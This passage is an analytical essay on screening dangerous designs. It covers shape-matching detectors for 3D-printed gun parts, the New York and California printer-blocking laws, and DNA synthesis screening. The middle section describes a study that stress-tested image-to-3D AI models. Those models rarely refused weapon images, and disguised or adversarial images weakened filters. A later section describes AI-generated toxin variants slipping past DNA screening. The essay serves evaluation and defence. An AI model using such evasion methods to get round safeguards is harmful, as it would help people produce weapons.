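If someone rotates the sphere, the pole and the pattern move with it. Every point stays at the same angle from the pole, so the calculation is unchanged and the eigenvalue is still 2. The pole's direction does not matter because Δ depends only on distances along the surface. For the same reason, rotating any other shape leaves its eigenvalues unchanged.

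Doubling the radius reduces each eigenvalue to a quarter of what it was. A step of one degree covers twice the distance, so every slope is half as steep. The operator takes a slope twice, which halves the result twice.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue, radius 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Eigenvalue, radius 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Ratio to the first, either radius | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

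A detector that compares proportions can recognise a shape at any size, so rescaling does not disguise it. However, the detector will also match an oversized display model unless it separately checks the print size.

The equation can't be solved by hand for an ordinary machine part, so a program approximates the solution from the triangles of the mesh. An and del Castillo (2025) report in *An AI Approach for Learning the Spectrum of the Laplace-Beltrami Operator* that the time this takes grows in proportion to the number of points in the mesh multiplied by the number of eigenvalues. Covering the same surface with different triangles gives nearly the same answer, so rebuilding the mesh does not hide a part.

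*Practical Implementation of an End-to-End Methodology for SPC of 3-D Part Geometry* (2025) applies the method to factory quality control, scanning finished parts and monitoring their eigenvalues without first aligning the scans. Inspectors want a small change in the eigenvalues to raise an alarm because it may reveal a defect, whereas a detector for disguised gun parts should overlook small changes. The operator has to decide how close a match must be, as with the distance between two perceptual hashes. Two different shapes can also have identical eigenvalues, the simplest case being a part and its mirror image.

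### How much 1,000 clean files can show

The lab's results are good evidence that a program can recognise a listed device after common changes to the file. This is a narrower claim than the lab's conclusion that "The technology is there". As the lab acknowledges, the results don't yet show that error rates are low enough for deployment. Its target is a false positive rate below 0.01%, or one in 10,000, and a false negative rate below 0.1%.

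If a detector flags none of n benign files, the test shows with 95% confidence only that its false positive rate f is below about 3/n, as with Murdoch's tests of the banknote software. The rule comes from setting (1 − f)ⁿ, the chance that the detector flags none of the n files, equal to 0.05. A detector that wrongly flags one benign file in 400 would still flag none of 1,000 such files about 8% of the time.

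| Benign files with no false alarm | Highest false positive rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

The Columbia result is compatible with a false positive rate 30 times higher than the target. To support the target, the lab would need to test about 30,000 benign files with no false alarms, or about 47,000 with one. The lab estimates that it needs datasets 10 to 100 times larger. The upper end of that range would be more than enough to support the false positive target, but the lower end would not be enough. The lab says it already has the data and lacks only computing power, because it kept the files on a personal laptop to avoid copying real weapon designs to a shared server.

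Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing told WTOP News that there are over 3 million 3D printers in the world. If a law required detectors on all of them and each printed one new file a week, the detectors would check 156 million files a year. At a false-positive rate of 0.3%, they would wrongly block about 470,000 of them, compared with about 16,000 at 0.01%.

The two neural networks may be further from the target, but nobody can tell because the lab reports their AUC and not their false positive rates. A network with an AUC of 0.9989 could still have a false positive rate eleven times the target.

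The signature's rate of missed devices looks better, at 2 in about 4,000 shapes, or 0.05%. The same kind of calculation puts the highest plausible rate at about 0.16%, slightly above the target. But this calculation wrongly assumes that the shapes are independent of one another.

### Twenty-eight designs and a fixed list of disguises

All the device shapes derive from 28 designs. The lab says that the models never saw the test shapes during training, but it does not report keeping any design out of training. It also says that the detectors were trained on a catalogue of designs and can recognise those designs and disguised versions of them. The test shapes were therefore probably new disguises of familiar designs, which makes the test a larger and more careful version of the one in *C3PO*. Four thousand successes on 28 designs show that the disguises seldom prevent detection, but not how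 well the detector would recognise a new design.

The lab acknowledges that a design missing from the catalogue will go undetected, and that new designs are the most likely form of evasion in practice. It could measure this problem with its existing data by training on 27 of the 28 designs, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each design. Even a perfect score would be only modest evidence, because a detector that misses one new design in ten could still catch all 28.

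A second limit is that the programs that disguise the files, which the lab calls adversaries, use a fixed list of disguises, whereas an adaptive attacker would respond to the detector's results. A detector in a slicer would run on the user's own computer, so an attacker could make unlimited attempts. Disguised gun parts may be easier to detect than disguised pictures, because an altered part still has to fit and work. No published test appears to measure how much this helps.

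The lab also expects the methods to work equally well for other regulated parts, and says that extending them would mostly require adding data. That is plausible for parts with a distinctive shape, but less so for parts that resemble plumbing. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told WTOP News that some harmless pipes might look like gun parts.

A longer catalogue of designs also produces more false alarms, as it does with perceptual hashes. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 0.01% with 1,000 designs in the catalogue, each design could match no more than about one benign file in 10 million.

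Outsiders can read the lab's code but can't repeat its test, because the designs are private. Releasing them would spread the files the detector is meant to stop. The lab says there is still no safe way to share the data, so for now other groups have to trust its figures or collect their own designs.

### Objects generated from photographs

Image-to-3D models are AI systems that turn a picture into a printable 3D shape, so people without design skills can make shapes that no catalogue contains. *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such systems refuse to produce three categories of dangerous objects: weapons that are dangerous as printed, such as knuckledusters; parts and templates, such as gun receivers and skimmers (devices that steal bank card data); and realistic replicas of guns. The test used 1,057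 images, made up of 114 originals and versions of them with other viewpoints, lower quality or a disguised appearance.

The commercial services flagged three requests, or 0.28%. Some of the images showed toy or science-fiction guns, which a filter might reasonably allow. Excluding those, Liu and colleagues count 759 images of harmful objects, so even if all three flagged requests used these images, the rate would be 0.4%.

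A request that passes detection does not always yield a working weapon. Two AI models rated how well each generated shape kept its dangerous features on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means the shape and proportions are right but the fine details are blurred. For the original images, the average was between 2.9 and 3.4, depending on the system. Five people who rated a sample of 240 shapes agreed moderately with the AI models' ranking.

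Liu and colleagues then tried three kinds of safeguard, starting with filters that check the user's picture. Four existing filters caught 0%, 1.3%, 3.9% and 27.3% of the harmful images. These filters were designed to find things like nudity, which a clean photograph of a metal part doesn't contain. A filter the researchers trained for the purpose caught 87% of the harmful images, but it also flagged 7.4% of the lookalikes, which are harmless objects that resemble the harmful ones, such as decorative necklaces and toy guns. Pixel changes of the kind used against image classifiers lowered the share of parts and templates it caught from about 90% to about 70%.

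The second safeguard retrains the generating model to produce a plain cube whenever the picture shows a forbidden object. This worked for one type of model, but for another, Liu and colleagues found no setting that improved safety without making its ordinary objects worse. The third safeguard is a filter that examines the finished shape. The researchers tested all three together on a mixture of original, disguised and adversarial images.

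| Safeguards in use | Harmful shapes still produced | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Image filter | about 30% | about 4% |
| Image filter and retrained model | under 5% | about 11% |
| Image filter, retrained model and shape filter | under 1% | about 11% |

A service that blocked one harmless request in nine would lose customers quickly. The alarms would also be of little use to a reviewer, because if one request in 1,000 were harmful, only about one blocked request in 110 would be. The rate for ordinary customers may be lower, since many of the harmless test requests seem to have resembled harmful ones. For the type of model that the researchers could not retrain, the two filters alone let through about 6% of the harmful shapes.

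### Recognising a design and recognising a kind of object

The two 2026 studies don't contradict each other, because they tested detectors on different tasks. The Columbia detectors had to recognise 28 designs and their disguised versions, which is catalogue matching. Liu and colleagues needed detectors that could recognise any knuckleduster, receiver or replica, including ones nobody had seen before. This is category recognition, which is harder than catalogue matching for shapes, as it is for pictures.

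Both studies used PointNet, which allows a rough comparison. In the Columbia test it reached an AUC of 0.9938. Liu and colleagues trained it as a shape filter on 500 harmful shapes, 200 lookalikes and 800 ordinary objects, and it did about as well as two simple statistics computed from the shape. The better shape filters had F1 scores of 0.7 to 0.8. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most of the harmful items and most of its alarms are correct. A detector with an AUC above 0.99 would normally have an F1 score well above 0.9 on such a mixture, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Part of it may arise because the generated shapes had blurrier details than files drawn by a designer.

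Many of the errors involved lookalikes, which are harmless parts shaped like gun parts. The shape filter with the best overall results classified only 67.3% of them correctly and wrongly flagged the rest, almost a third. A much simpler method, which measures the distances between random pairs of points on the surface, classified 87.6% correctly. The Columbia lab's benign files were everyday objects and mechanical parts, and the lab doesn't report choosing any for their resemblance to the devices. Its 1,000 clean results are therefore weak evidence of how its method would handle the harmless parts most likely to cause false alarms.

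Some objects can't be classified reliably from shape alone. Weinberg notes that a gun component can look very similar to a part for a door hinge or a tool housing, and that even advanced engineering software can't reliably work out a part's purpose from its geometry. A legal imitation firearm may also have the same geometry as an illegal one. US federal law requires imitation firearms to have a bright orange tip, but a file that stores only a list of triangles doesn't record colour.

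Weinberg's argument is much stronger against category recognition than against matching. A matching program only has to find that a file's shape is nearly the same as one on a list of parts whose function is already known. The remaining risk is that an innocent part has almost the same shape. This may be very rare for small devices with an unusual form, and the Columbia lab could test this by adding lookalikes to its benign files.

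The lab suggests that future methods should catch new designs by assessing whether a shape could function as a device, instead of whether it resembles a listed one. This would address the most important weakness, but it would be a different technology from the one in the benchmark, and the lab has not tested it.

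## The New York and California laws on gun detection in 3D printers

New York and California both passed laws in 2026 that could eventually ban the sale of 3D printers without software that checks each file for gun parts. Neither ban has taken effect, and each depends on a finding that the check is feasible. The Columbia tests measured whether software can recognise a gun part. For the laws to work, printers must also refuse to make the part when their owners want it made. These are separate problems, but people in the debate often use evidence about one to draw conclusions about the other.

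### New York's expert panel

New York's rule is part of the state budget, which became law on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C* (2026), the budget act, describes blocking technology as hardware, software or firmware (a device's built-in program) "capable of ensuring" that a printer starts no job until an algorithm has evaluated the file and cleared it. The algorithm must block files for firearms, their major components, unfinished frames and receivers, and any part "designed and intended" to turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. The rule also covers machines that cut objects from solid material, such as computer-controlled mills.

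Three state bodies must first convene a working group of experts to recommend minimum performance standards. If everyone uses all the time the act allows, the dates are as follows.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The state convenes the working group | 90 days | August 2026 |
| The group makes its recommendations | 1 year | August 2027 |
| The state publishes rules | 9 months | May 2028 |
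| The sales ban begins | 1 year | May 2029 |

There seem to be no news reports of the group having met. If it decides that blocking technology is not feasible, the state does not have to write rules until the group decides otherwise, and the act sets no end date for this process. In an earlier article, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that sceptical experts on the panel could "at best pause the clock".

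The act also lets the state build a library of gun files, including scans of seized weapons, and share it with printer makers, software companies and researchers. The Columbia lab reported that nobody had a safe way to share gun designs for testing, a problem the library would ease.

The penalties are poorly suited to printers. The attorney general can ask a court to stop illegal sales, and anyone harmed by them can sue for damages. A $5,000 penalty for each "qualified product" applies only to members of the gun industry, and the act's definitions of both terms cover guns, ammunition, components and gun files. Read literally, the act would not apply this penalty to a shop that sells only printers. Removing the blocking technology is not an offence in itself, although making a gun without a serial number (a "ghost gun") is a felony.

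### How California's bill changed

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2047 in February 2026 with the backing of Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group. Legislators amended it five times. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the official summary of each version.

| Version | Who vouches for the detector | Start of the sales ban | Crime to disable the detector in order to make guns |
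|---|---|---|---|
| February, as introduced | The state certifies algorithms and verifies printers | 1 March 2029 | Yes |
| 18 May | The manufacturer | 1 March 2029 | Yes |
| 15 June | The manufacturer | 1 December 2029 | Yes |
| 2 July | The manufacturer | 1 December 2029 | No |
| 17 August | Left open until an outside standard exists | None | No |
| 28 August, as passed | Left open until an outside standard exists | One year after the state publishes its rules | No |

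The criminal offence in California's AB 2047 was removed two days after a hearing by the California Senate Committee on Public Safety. The committee's staff analysis for that hearing, *AB 2047* (2026), questions what conduct "circumvent" would cover, but considers hobbyists fairly safe because prosecutors would have to prove an intent to make guns. It also doubts that the state's Department of Justice has the expertise to write or judge technical standards. By late August the bill called for ASTM International, a private organisation that develops technical standards by consensus, to act first.

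The governor signed the bill on 26 September. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the department must check every three months, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology in 3D printers that demonstrates the technology is feasible. If it has, the department has 24 months to publish its own rules, and the sales ban starts a year after that.

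Committee staff had heard that ASTM would publish its standard only a few months before September 2028. If the department accepted the standard in July 2028 and took all the time it is allowed, the ban would start in July 2031, about two years after New York's. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department may stop checking. Delay by ASTM could therefore end the California scheme, whereas an unfavourable finding in New York only postpones that state's ban.

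Some late changes to the California bill went against industry. The June version exempted the resale of older printers, as well as printers sold only to aerospace, biomedical, automotive and engineering companies. The final law exempts only printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry, though the department may add other exceptions. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* points out that owners of existing machines don't have to install anything. But the ban covers any sale of a printer without the technology, so someone who sells a ten-year-old printer after the start date would apparently break the law. New York's wording has the same effect.

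The final California text makes such sales unlawful but sets no penalty. Earlier versions included a right to sue sellers, which the final text drops. Enforcement would presumably have to rely on more general laws.

### What "feasible" means

Both laws depend on feasibility, but neither sets a limit on how many harmless files a feasible detector may block or how many gun parts it may miss. California's June version required "a high degree of accuracy" and an acceptably low level of evasion, but gave no numbers for either. Committee staff looked for existing performance standards for this kind of algorithm and found none.

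The missing numbers could determine whether a panel calls the technology feasible. The Columbia test, for example, was too small to show that any detector meets the lab's own target for false alarms. A panel could accept the lab's result as it stands and call the technology feasible, or it could insist on evidence that a detector meets the target and wait for a larger test.

The definitions in the two laws are stricter about requiring printers to enforce the check than about how accurately the check identifies gun files. Blocking technology must be capable of "ensuring" that the printer starts no job before an algorithm has cleared the file, but the algorithm only has to meet a standard that will be written later. A company could therefore meet the accuracy standard and still fail the definition because its customers can switch the check off.

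### Whether software can recognise the parts

Arguments that detection is feasible, including Physna's claim that geometric search is mature, rely mostly on software's ability to recognize objects. Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*, quotes Solomon Diamond, an engineer at Dartmouth College, who compares the idea to a phone app that names trees and flowers from a photo. The Columbia results support Physna's claim for parts already in a catalogue.

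The main objection is that an object's purpose can't be determined from its shape, which Michael Weinberg illustrates by comparing gun components with door hinges and tool housings. New York's definition of conversion parts makes this harder, because it depends on what somebody "designed and intended" the part to do. A list of triangles doesn't record that intention, so an algorithm can only check whether the shape resembles a part that a person has already judged. In practice, the rule would probably become catalogue matching, and the contents of the catalogue would determine which objects printers block.

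Diamond's comparison also overlooks that a person who wants to print a gun part may change the file to avoid detection, while a flower doesn't change its petals to confuse an app. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, made this argument in 2018 in Boing Boing's *A proposal to stop 3D printers from making guns*, a response to *C3PO*, the project that trained a network on print files of 22 models. The people who drew those models had not tried to avoid detection, so in his view the network's success doesn't show whether someone could. He gave the example of Google, which once ranked web pages largely by how many other pages linked to them. Links were a very reliable sign of relevance until people began creating them to manipulate the ranking.

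Doctorow was right about *C3PO*, which included no disguised files. His argument is weaker against the Columbia test, which did include them, but it still applies to evaders who adapt their disguises to the detector. Unlike link spammers, though, these evaders can only make changes that leave the part working in a gun.

### Whether a printer can be made to obey

In *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier sympathises with New York's goals but says that the solution "just won't work" because it has the same problem as digital rights management, the software that tries to stop people copying films and books. In both cases, a company sells someone a general-purpose computer and then tries to stop the owner from using it for one particular thing. Schneier doesn't discuss error rates, and his objection would apply even to a perfect detector.

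Earlier versions of the California bill listed several designs that would make a printer comply. The first two in this table come from the committee analysis, and 3D Printing Industry's *California bill targeting 3D printed firearms passes Assembly* mentions the third.

| Design | How it would work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the firmware | The printer evaluates the instructions it receives and refuses the ones it flags | Most consumer printers lack the computing power, and shapes are harder to recognise at this stage |
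| Tied software | The printer accepts instructions from only one slicer, which checks the shape first | The owner can't choose another slicer |
| Handshake authentication | The software presumably has to identify itself to the printer before a job starts | Independent programs would need the manufacturer's permission |

All three designs work only if the owner doesn't change the printer's software. The groups that opposed the bill say people can modify their printers or build new ones from common components. Few people could modify or build a colour copier, which is one reason the banknote detectors have lasted.

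Doctorow expected the lock itself to cause harm. To keep owners out, a manufacturer would have to hide how the printer works, and could use US laws against bypassing digital locks to silence researchers who find faults. People who make illegal guns would ignore those laws and could still share the faults they found. California's final law protects people who distribute gun files solely to develop or test blocking technology, but that protection doesn't cover research on a printer's locks.

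A rough calculation shows how much depends on obedience. Let c be the share of attempts to print gun parts that take place on printers with a detector, k the share of those printers on which the detector is still working, and d the detection rate. Then

share of attempts stopped = c × k × d

Suppose k is 0.8 and owners replace a fifth of all printers each year, so that c, the share of printers with a detector, is 0.4 two years after a ban. With the Columbia lab's best detection rate of 99.95%, the law would stop 32% of attempts. With a detector that caught 90%, it would stop 29%. Doubling c would raise the 32% to 64%.

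The values of c and k are invented, and both may be too high, because someone who plans to print guns has a reason to keep an old printer or buy one in another state. Still, after a few years of sales, the quality of the detector would matter much less than how many of the relevant printers had one. Barros Farrar, in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, considers it likely that manufacturers would fit the detector to every printer they sell instead of making special versions for two large states.

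### Whether imperfect blocking would help

Supporters reply that a law doesn't need to stop everybody. Barros Farrar describes the rule as a bet that the inconvenience will discourage most would-be gunmakers, and says that laws have changed behaviour before by removing easy options. The California Police Chiefs Association says that blocking a print stops a gun from being made, whereas the police normally act afterwards. California already bans unlicensed people from printing guns, so for them the detector would enforce an existing law.

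Bill Decker's Association of 3D Printing supports both states' efforts, but Decker told Lieb that "it's not going to work" and that criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere.

The inconvenience argument is plausible for someone who downloads a popular file and presses print. It is strongest if most illegal printed guns come from such files, because catalogue matching would then affect most offenders and its inability to detect new designs would matter less. California's June version relied on this idea. It would have required detectors to recognise, at a minimum, files commonly shared on internet forums and modified versions of them.

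There is little evidence for this. The bill's announcement from the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (2026) cites an Everytown report, which used data from twenty cities and found that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. This is fast growth, but the percentage doesn't show how many guns there were or which files people used. New York's planned scans of seized weapons could supply the missing evidence by letting the state count how many match files already in circulation.

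The wider figures don't isolate printed guns either. According to Lieb, US police reported about 1,600 privately made crime guns to federal authorities in 2017 and almost 27,500 in 2023. The federal report doesn't give the number made with printers, and the total also rises when more police departments report their finds. In California, police recovered 23% fewer ghost guns in 2023 than in 2021. Printed guns could still have increased over that period, because ghost guns also include those assembled from kits, which both California and the federal government restricted in 2022.

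The seizures that supporters cite vary in relevance. Everytown for Gun Safety's *California Legislature passes groundbreaking legislation to stop 3D printed guns* mentions two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in the bedroom of an 18-year-old in San Jose. A detector might well have stopped him if he was using shared files and an unmodified printer. Bauer-Kahan also cited a raid in Santa Rosa in which police found three printers and 167 firearms, 150 of them with obliterated serial numbers. Those 150 guns once had serial numbers, so most of the 167 were probably not printed.

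### What scanning would cost lawful users

Opponents in California included the National Rifle Association, the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, repair campaigners and several aerospace companies. A coalition of technology and civil rights groups told the Senate committee that algorithms could mistake toys, film props and simple geometric shapes for gun parts. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation gave Lieb the example of an S-shaped wall hanger that resembles a part for converting a rifle.

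A false alarm may matter little to someone printing a wall hanger, but more to someone who revises a design every day. *From Ukraine's War Effort to U.S. Restrictions*, a trade-press article from November 2026, describes volunteers in more than 20 countries who print parts such as drone nose cones for Ukraine and change the designs as soon as soldiers report problems. In the article, Cody Wilson, who founded a group that distributes gun designs, argues that restricting 3D printers would undermine the US government's own aim of a workforce skilled in manufacturing. He has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the aerospace companies' opposition suggests that the worry extends beyond gun enthusiasts.

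The Columbia lab's detectors ran on an ordinary laptop, so a slicer on the user's own computer could check files without sending them anywhere. The coalition therefore goes too far when it argues that, because printers lack the hardware to analyse shapes, the only feasible method is to send every file to the manufacturer, which could then see everything its customers make.

A check on the user's computer loses the advantages of a chokepoint, and the user may be able to remove the check. A check on the manufacturer's server keeps those advantages, but the manufacturer sees the files. Neither law specifies which to use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that New York's bill had no safeguards against the most intrusive kind of scanning.

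Opponents also expect the list of forbidden objects to grow. Doctorow predicted that governments would ask for printers to block satirical statuettes, and that companies would ask the same for copies of their products and parts. He cited blocklists in Europe and Australia that began with child abuse imagery and later included other material. Barros Farrar says nobody currently plans to extend New York's scheme beyond firearms. The act limits the state's library to guns and gun parts, so a wider mandate would need a new law, but the act doesn't stop a manufacturer from using the same software to block copies of its own spare parts.

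### Other states and other methods

In July, Mir (2026) warned in *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* that other states might copy New York's rules before those rules took effect. California copied them in a weaker form within three months. TechRadar reported on 9 October that Colorado and Washington were pursuing comparable measures, but that neither had yet become an equivalent statewide requirement.

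Officials are also trying methods that don't need a detector. On 5 October 2026 San Diego County sued Polymaker, which makes plastic filament for 3D printers, according to Tom's Hardware's *State of California sues 3D printer filament company Polymaker* (2026). California law counts anything marketed for use as the frame or receiver of a gun as a regulated part, and the county argues that Polymaker brought its filament under that definition by promoting it to gun enthusiasts. The county accepts in its complaint that the filament itself is legal. Tom's Hardware warns that a win for the county could expose suppliers of all kinds of materials to claims over how other people use them.

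New York's budget also targets the pistols that fit the kind of conversion part used in the Columbia benchmark. From 31 May 2027, gun dealers generally may not sell pistols that people can readily convert with such a part. In WXXI News' *Gun groups sue over NY law* (2026), Samuel Levy of Everytown says the aim is to make the parts obsolete. Disguising the file would not help, because the printed part would not fit new pistols. Gun-rights groups have sued over the pistol ban in federal court. Even if the ban survives, the part would still fit many guns for years, because current owners may keep their pistols.

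## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Unlike the owner of a 3D printer, who controls the machine that makes the part, a laboratory that needs a gene usually sends the sequence to a company that makes and ships the DNA. The customer can't switch off or examine the company's detector, and has to give a name, an address and a way to pay. Each order costs money, and a suspicious one may be reported to the police, so trial and error is a bad way to find a design that would pass.

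*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes DNA synthesis as a choke point for AI protein design, because a design is only a text file until somebody makes the molecule. Companies began to screen orders before any government asked them to. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), the chemical synthesis of a virus in 2002 showed that people could misuse the technology, and private companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s. The US government first issued guidance in 2010, as voluntary best practice.

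### Comparing an order with the catalogue

DNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical unit called nucleotides, which biologists write as letters. A gene is a stretch of DNA that tells a cell how to build a protein, which is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid. Suppliers compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins and review any match above a threshold, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*. This is catalogue matching, but it uses a similarity score instead of the distance between two perceptual hashes.

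The simplest score counts matching letters. Suppose the catalogue has one entry, the English phrase SHUT THE GATE AT NIGHT, which has 18 letters without spaces. The program lines up each order with the entry and flags the order if at least 12 letters match.

| Order | Letters that match the listed phrase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SHUT THE GATE AT NIGHT | 18 of 18 | Flagged |
| SHUT THE GATE BY NIGHT | 16 of 18 | Flagged |
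| CLOSE BARRIER AT DUSK | 1 of 18 | Passed |
| PAINT EVERY SPOON RED | 1 of 18 | Passed |

The third phrase means almost the same as the listed one, but it scores no higher than an instruction about spoons. A threshold low enough to catch it would also flag the instruction about spoons.

Unlike this program, real ones can leave gaps when lining up letters, subtracting a penalty for each gap. If someone orders SHUT THE GATES AT NIGHT, the extra S pushes the later letters one place along, so only the first 11 line up without a gap. With one point for a match, minus one for a mismatch and minus two for a gap, this order scores 18 − 2 = 16, close to the 18 points of an exact copy.

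The software compares proteins as well as DNA. Three DNA letters specify one amino acid, and there are 64 possible triplets for 20 amino acids, so different stretches of DNA can produce an identical protein. Translating the order into amino acids before the comparison removes that difference. A gene may begin anywhere in the order and lie on either of DNA's two strands, so the program typically translates from three starting points on each strand.

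Chance matches cause few false alarms in orders of reasonable length. There are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of 50 nucleotides, so two unrelated ones will practically never be identical. Related organisms cause more false alarms, because a dangerous microbe shares many routine genes with harmless relatives. A program can reduce these alarms by searching a large collection of harmless and hazardous sequences together and flagging an order only when its closest match is hazardous. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes*, Natalio Krasnogor, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, described current industry screening as largely a best-match approach.

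### Checking the customer as well

Suppliers also check who is ordering, whether the institution is real, and whether the stated research makes sense. These checks matter because people who intend harm seem to be extremely rare among customers. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA manufacturer, says in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* that the company referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years. He thinks the number of people trying to misuse DNA synthesis may be close to zero. So few referrals are good evidence that such orders are rare, but they can't include any that the company failed to notice.

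With a base rate this low, nearly every flagged order is a false positive, and a second check helps a great deal. If a check flags a share d of malicious orders and a share f of legitimate ones, then for a flagged order

odds that it is malicious = odds before the check × d/f

Suppose that one order in 200,000 is malicious, and that the sequence check flags 97% of malicious orders and 1% of the rest. The odds that a flagged order is malicious are then 97 times higher, or about 1 in 2,000. If 90% of the malicious customers and 1% of the legitimate ones behind flagged orders also fail the customer check, the odds for an order that fails both are another 90 times higher, or about 1 in 23, which leaves few enough false alarms for a reviewer to work through.

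The calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently, and they may not. Someone who works at a genuine laboratory would pass most customer checks whatever they ordered. Also, a supplier that refused only the orders flagged by both checks would stop just 87% of malicious orders, so a clean customer record isn't enough reason to release a clearly hazardous sequence.

### The 2025 test of screening software

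Wittmann and colleagues tested whether open-source AI software for designing proteins could produce variants of hazardous proteins that screening tools would miss. The twelve authors' affiliations, as listed in a follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), include Microsoft; the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies; and Aclid, Battelle and RTX BBN Technologies, which develop screening software. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, also took part.

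The team used computers to generate more than 75,000 protein variants, which Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, compares to paraphrases. A variant might keep the original protein's function while sharing few of its amino acids. The screening tools did not catch the variants reliably. Detection improved greatly after the companies updated their software.

The preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports that after the repair, the tools detected, on average, 97% of the variants that scored as more likely to work like the natural protein on computer measures. This figure is not a share of all 75,000 variants or the probability of catching a real criminal.

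An average can also hide a weak tool. Four hypothetical tools that caught 99%, 99%, 99% and 91% of variants would average 97%, but the weakest would miss nine times as many as each of the others. This limits how much the average should reassure a buyer or regulator, since anyone planning harm needs only one supplier's screening to fail. The 97% also comes from a fixed set of designs, so, like the Columbia gun-part results, it is little evidence of how well the tools would work against adaptive attackers.

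A computer predicted which variants would work, and nobody made any of the proteins to check. If most of the variants would have failed in the lab, the original gap was less serious than it appears from the count. But if the predictions were poor, some working variants may have been outside the group to which the 97% applies. Krasnogor added that producing enough of a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money, and that the study did not consider whether anyone could build the designs.

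Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told WBHM that laboratory tests would be an important reality check but tricky to do, because international treaties against biological weapons might forbid them. Researchers who test altered pictures can see at once whether a picture still shows what it should. The equivalent check for altered DNA could be a crime, so the evidence will probably continue to rest on prediction.

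### Repair before publication

The software companies learned about the weakness long before the public did. The project's web page, *The Paraphrase Project* (2025), lists an internal Microsoft report on the problem dated 27 October 2023, and *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that screening companies shipped their fixes before the paper appeared.

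Similarly, people who find security flaws in software usually report them privately to the maker, allow a fixed period for a repair, often 90 days, and then publish the details so that users know why they should update. The DNA team took almost two years and never published everything. IBBIS decides who has a legitimate need for the restricted data and software. Horvitz called this the first use of such an arrangement for hazardous information in a scientific publication.

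Publishing flaws in DNA screening calls for more caution than publishing flaws in software. People who install a software update are normally protecting their own computers, so they have a reason to hurry once a flaw is public. A DNA supplier that updates its screening pays to protect strangers, and customers can still order from suppliers that have not updated. Full publication would therefore put less pressure on DNA suppliers to act, and the hazard would last longer.

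A drawback of controlled access is that outsiders can't freely check the results. An independent body that vets requests would still be an improvement for the Columbia gun-part lab, whose test nobody else can repeat.

Diggans draws a different contrast with cybersecurity. Many attackers constantly probe computer systems, but DNA companies see almost none. This lowers the risk from any particular flaw, but the companies have to find flaws by testing because real attacks won't reveal them. Casadevall responded to the study by asking which vulnerabilities nobody knows about yet.

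### From resemblance to function

The repair improved detection of designs that were still measurably related to catalogue entries. Protein-design software is getting better at producing proteins with no close relative in nature. As hazardous designs become less similar to catalogue entries, their similarity scores fall towards those of unrelated harmless proteins, until no threshold separates the two. New gun designs escape a catalogue of known parts in much the same way. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free screening system and predicts that screening will prevent widespread access to the worst agents for many years, while advances in protein design gradually undermine it.

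The proposed remedy is to predict what a protein does and screen for that, which for other detectors would be called category recognition. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because very few possible proteins work. A chain of 100 amino acids can have 20¹⁰⁰ sequences, about 10¹³⁰, but physics and chemistry limit which ones can fold and function, and a model can learn those limits. The paper proposes starting with toxins, the easiest targets, and moving on to more complex ways in which pathogens cause disease. Toxins are presumably easier because a single protein can do the damage, whereas a pathogen usually depends on many parts working together.

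Unlike similarity screening, a functional detector would need a definition of which functions are hazardous, and at what strength. It would also need reliable examples of harmful and harmless proteins, but researchers hesitate to collect the harmful ones in one place. The harmless examples must include proteins that resemble harmful ones, since some medicines act on the body much as poisons do. Testers would have to confirm the predictions without making dangerous proteins. Until somebody publishes error rates from such a test, a functional detector would be safer as an extra reason for human review than as a replacement for the catalogue.

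A US standard due to take effect on 13 October 2026 would have required suppliers to flag sequences based on what they do, whether or not they resembled anything on a government list, before the tools for this were ready. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared. The government replaced the whole framework the following month.

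### The law in the United States

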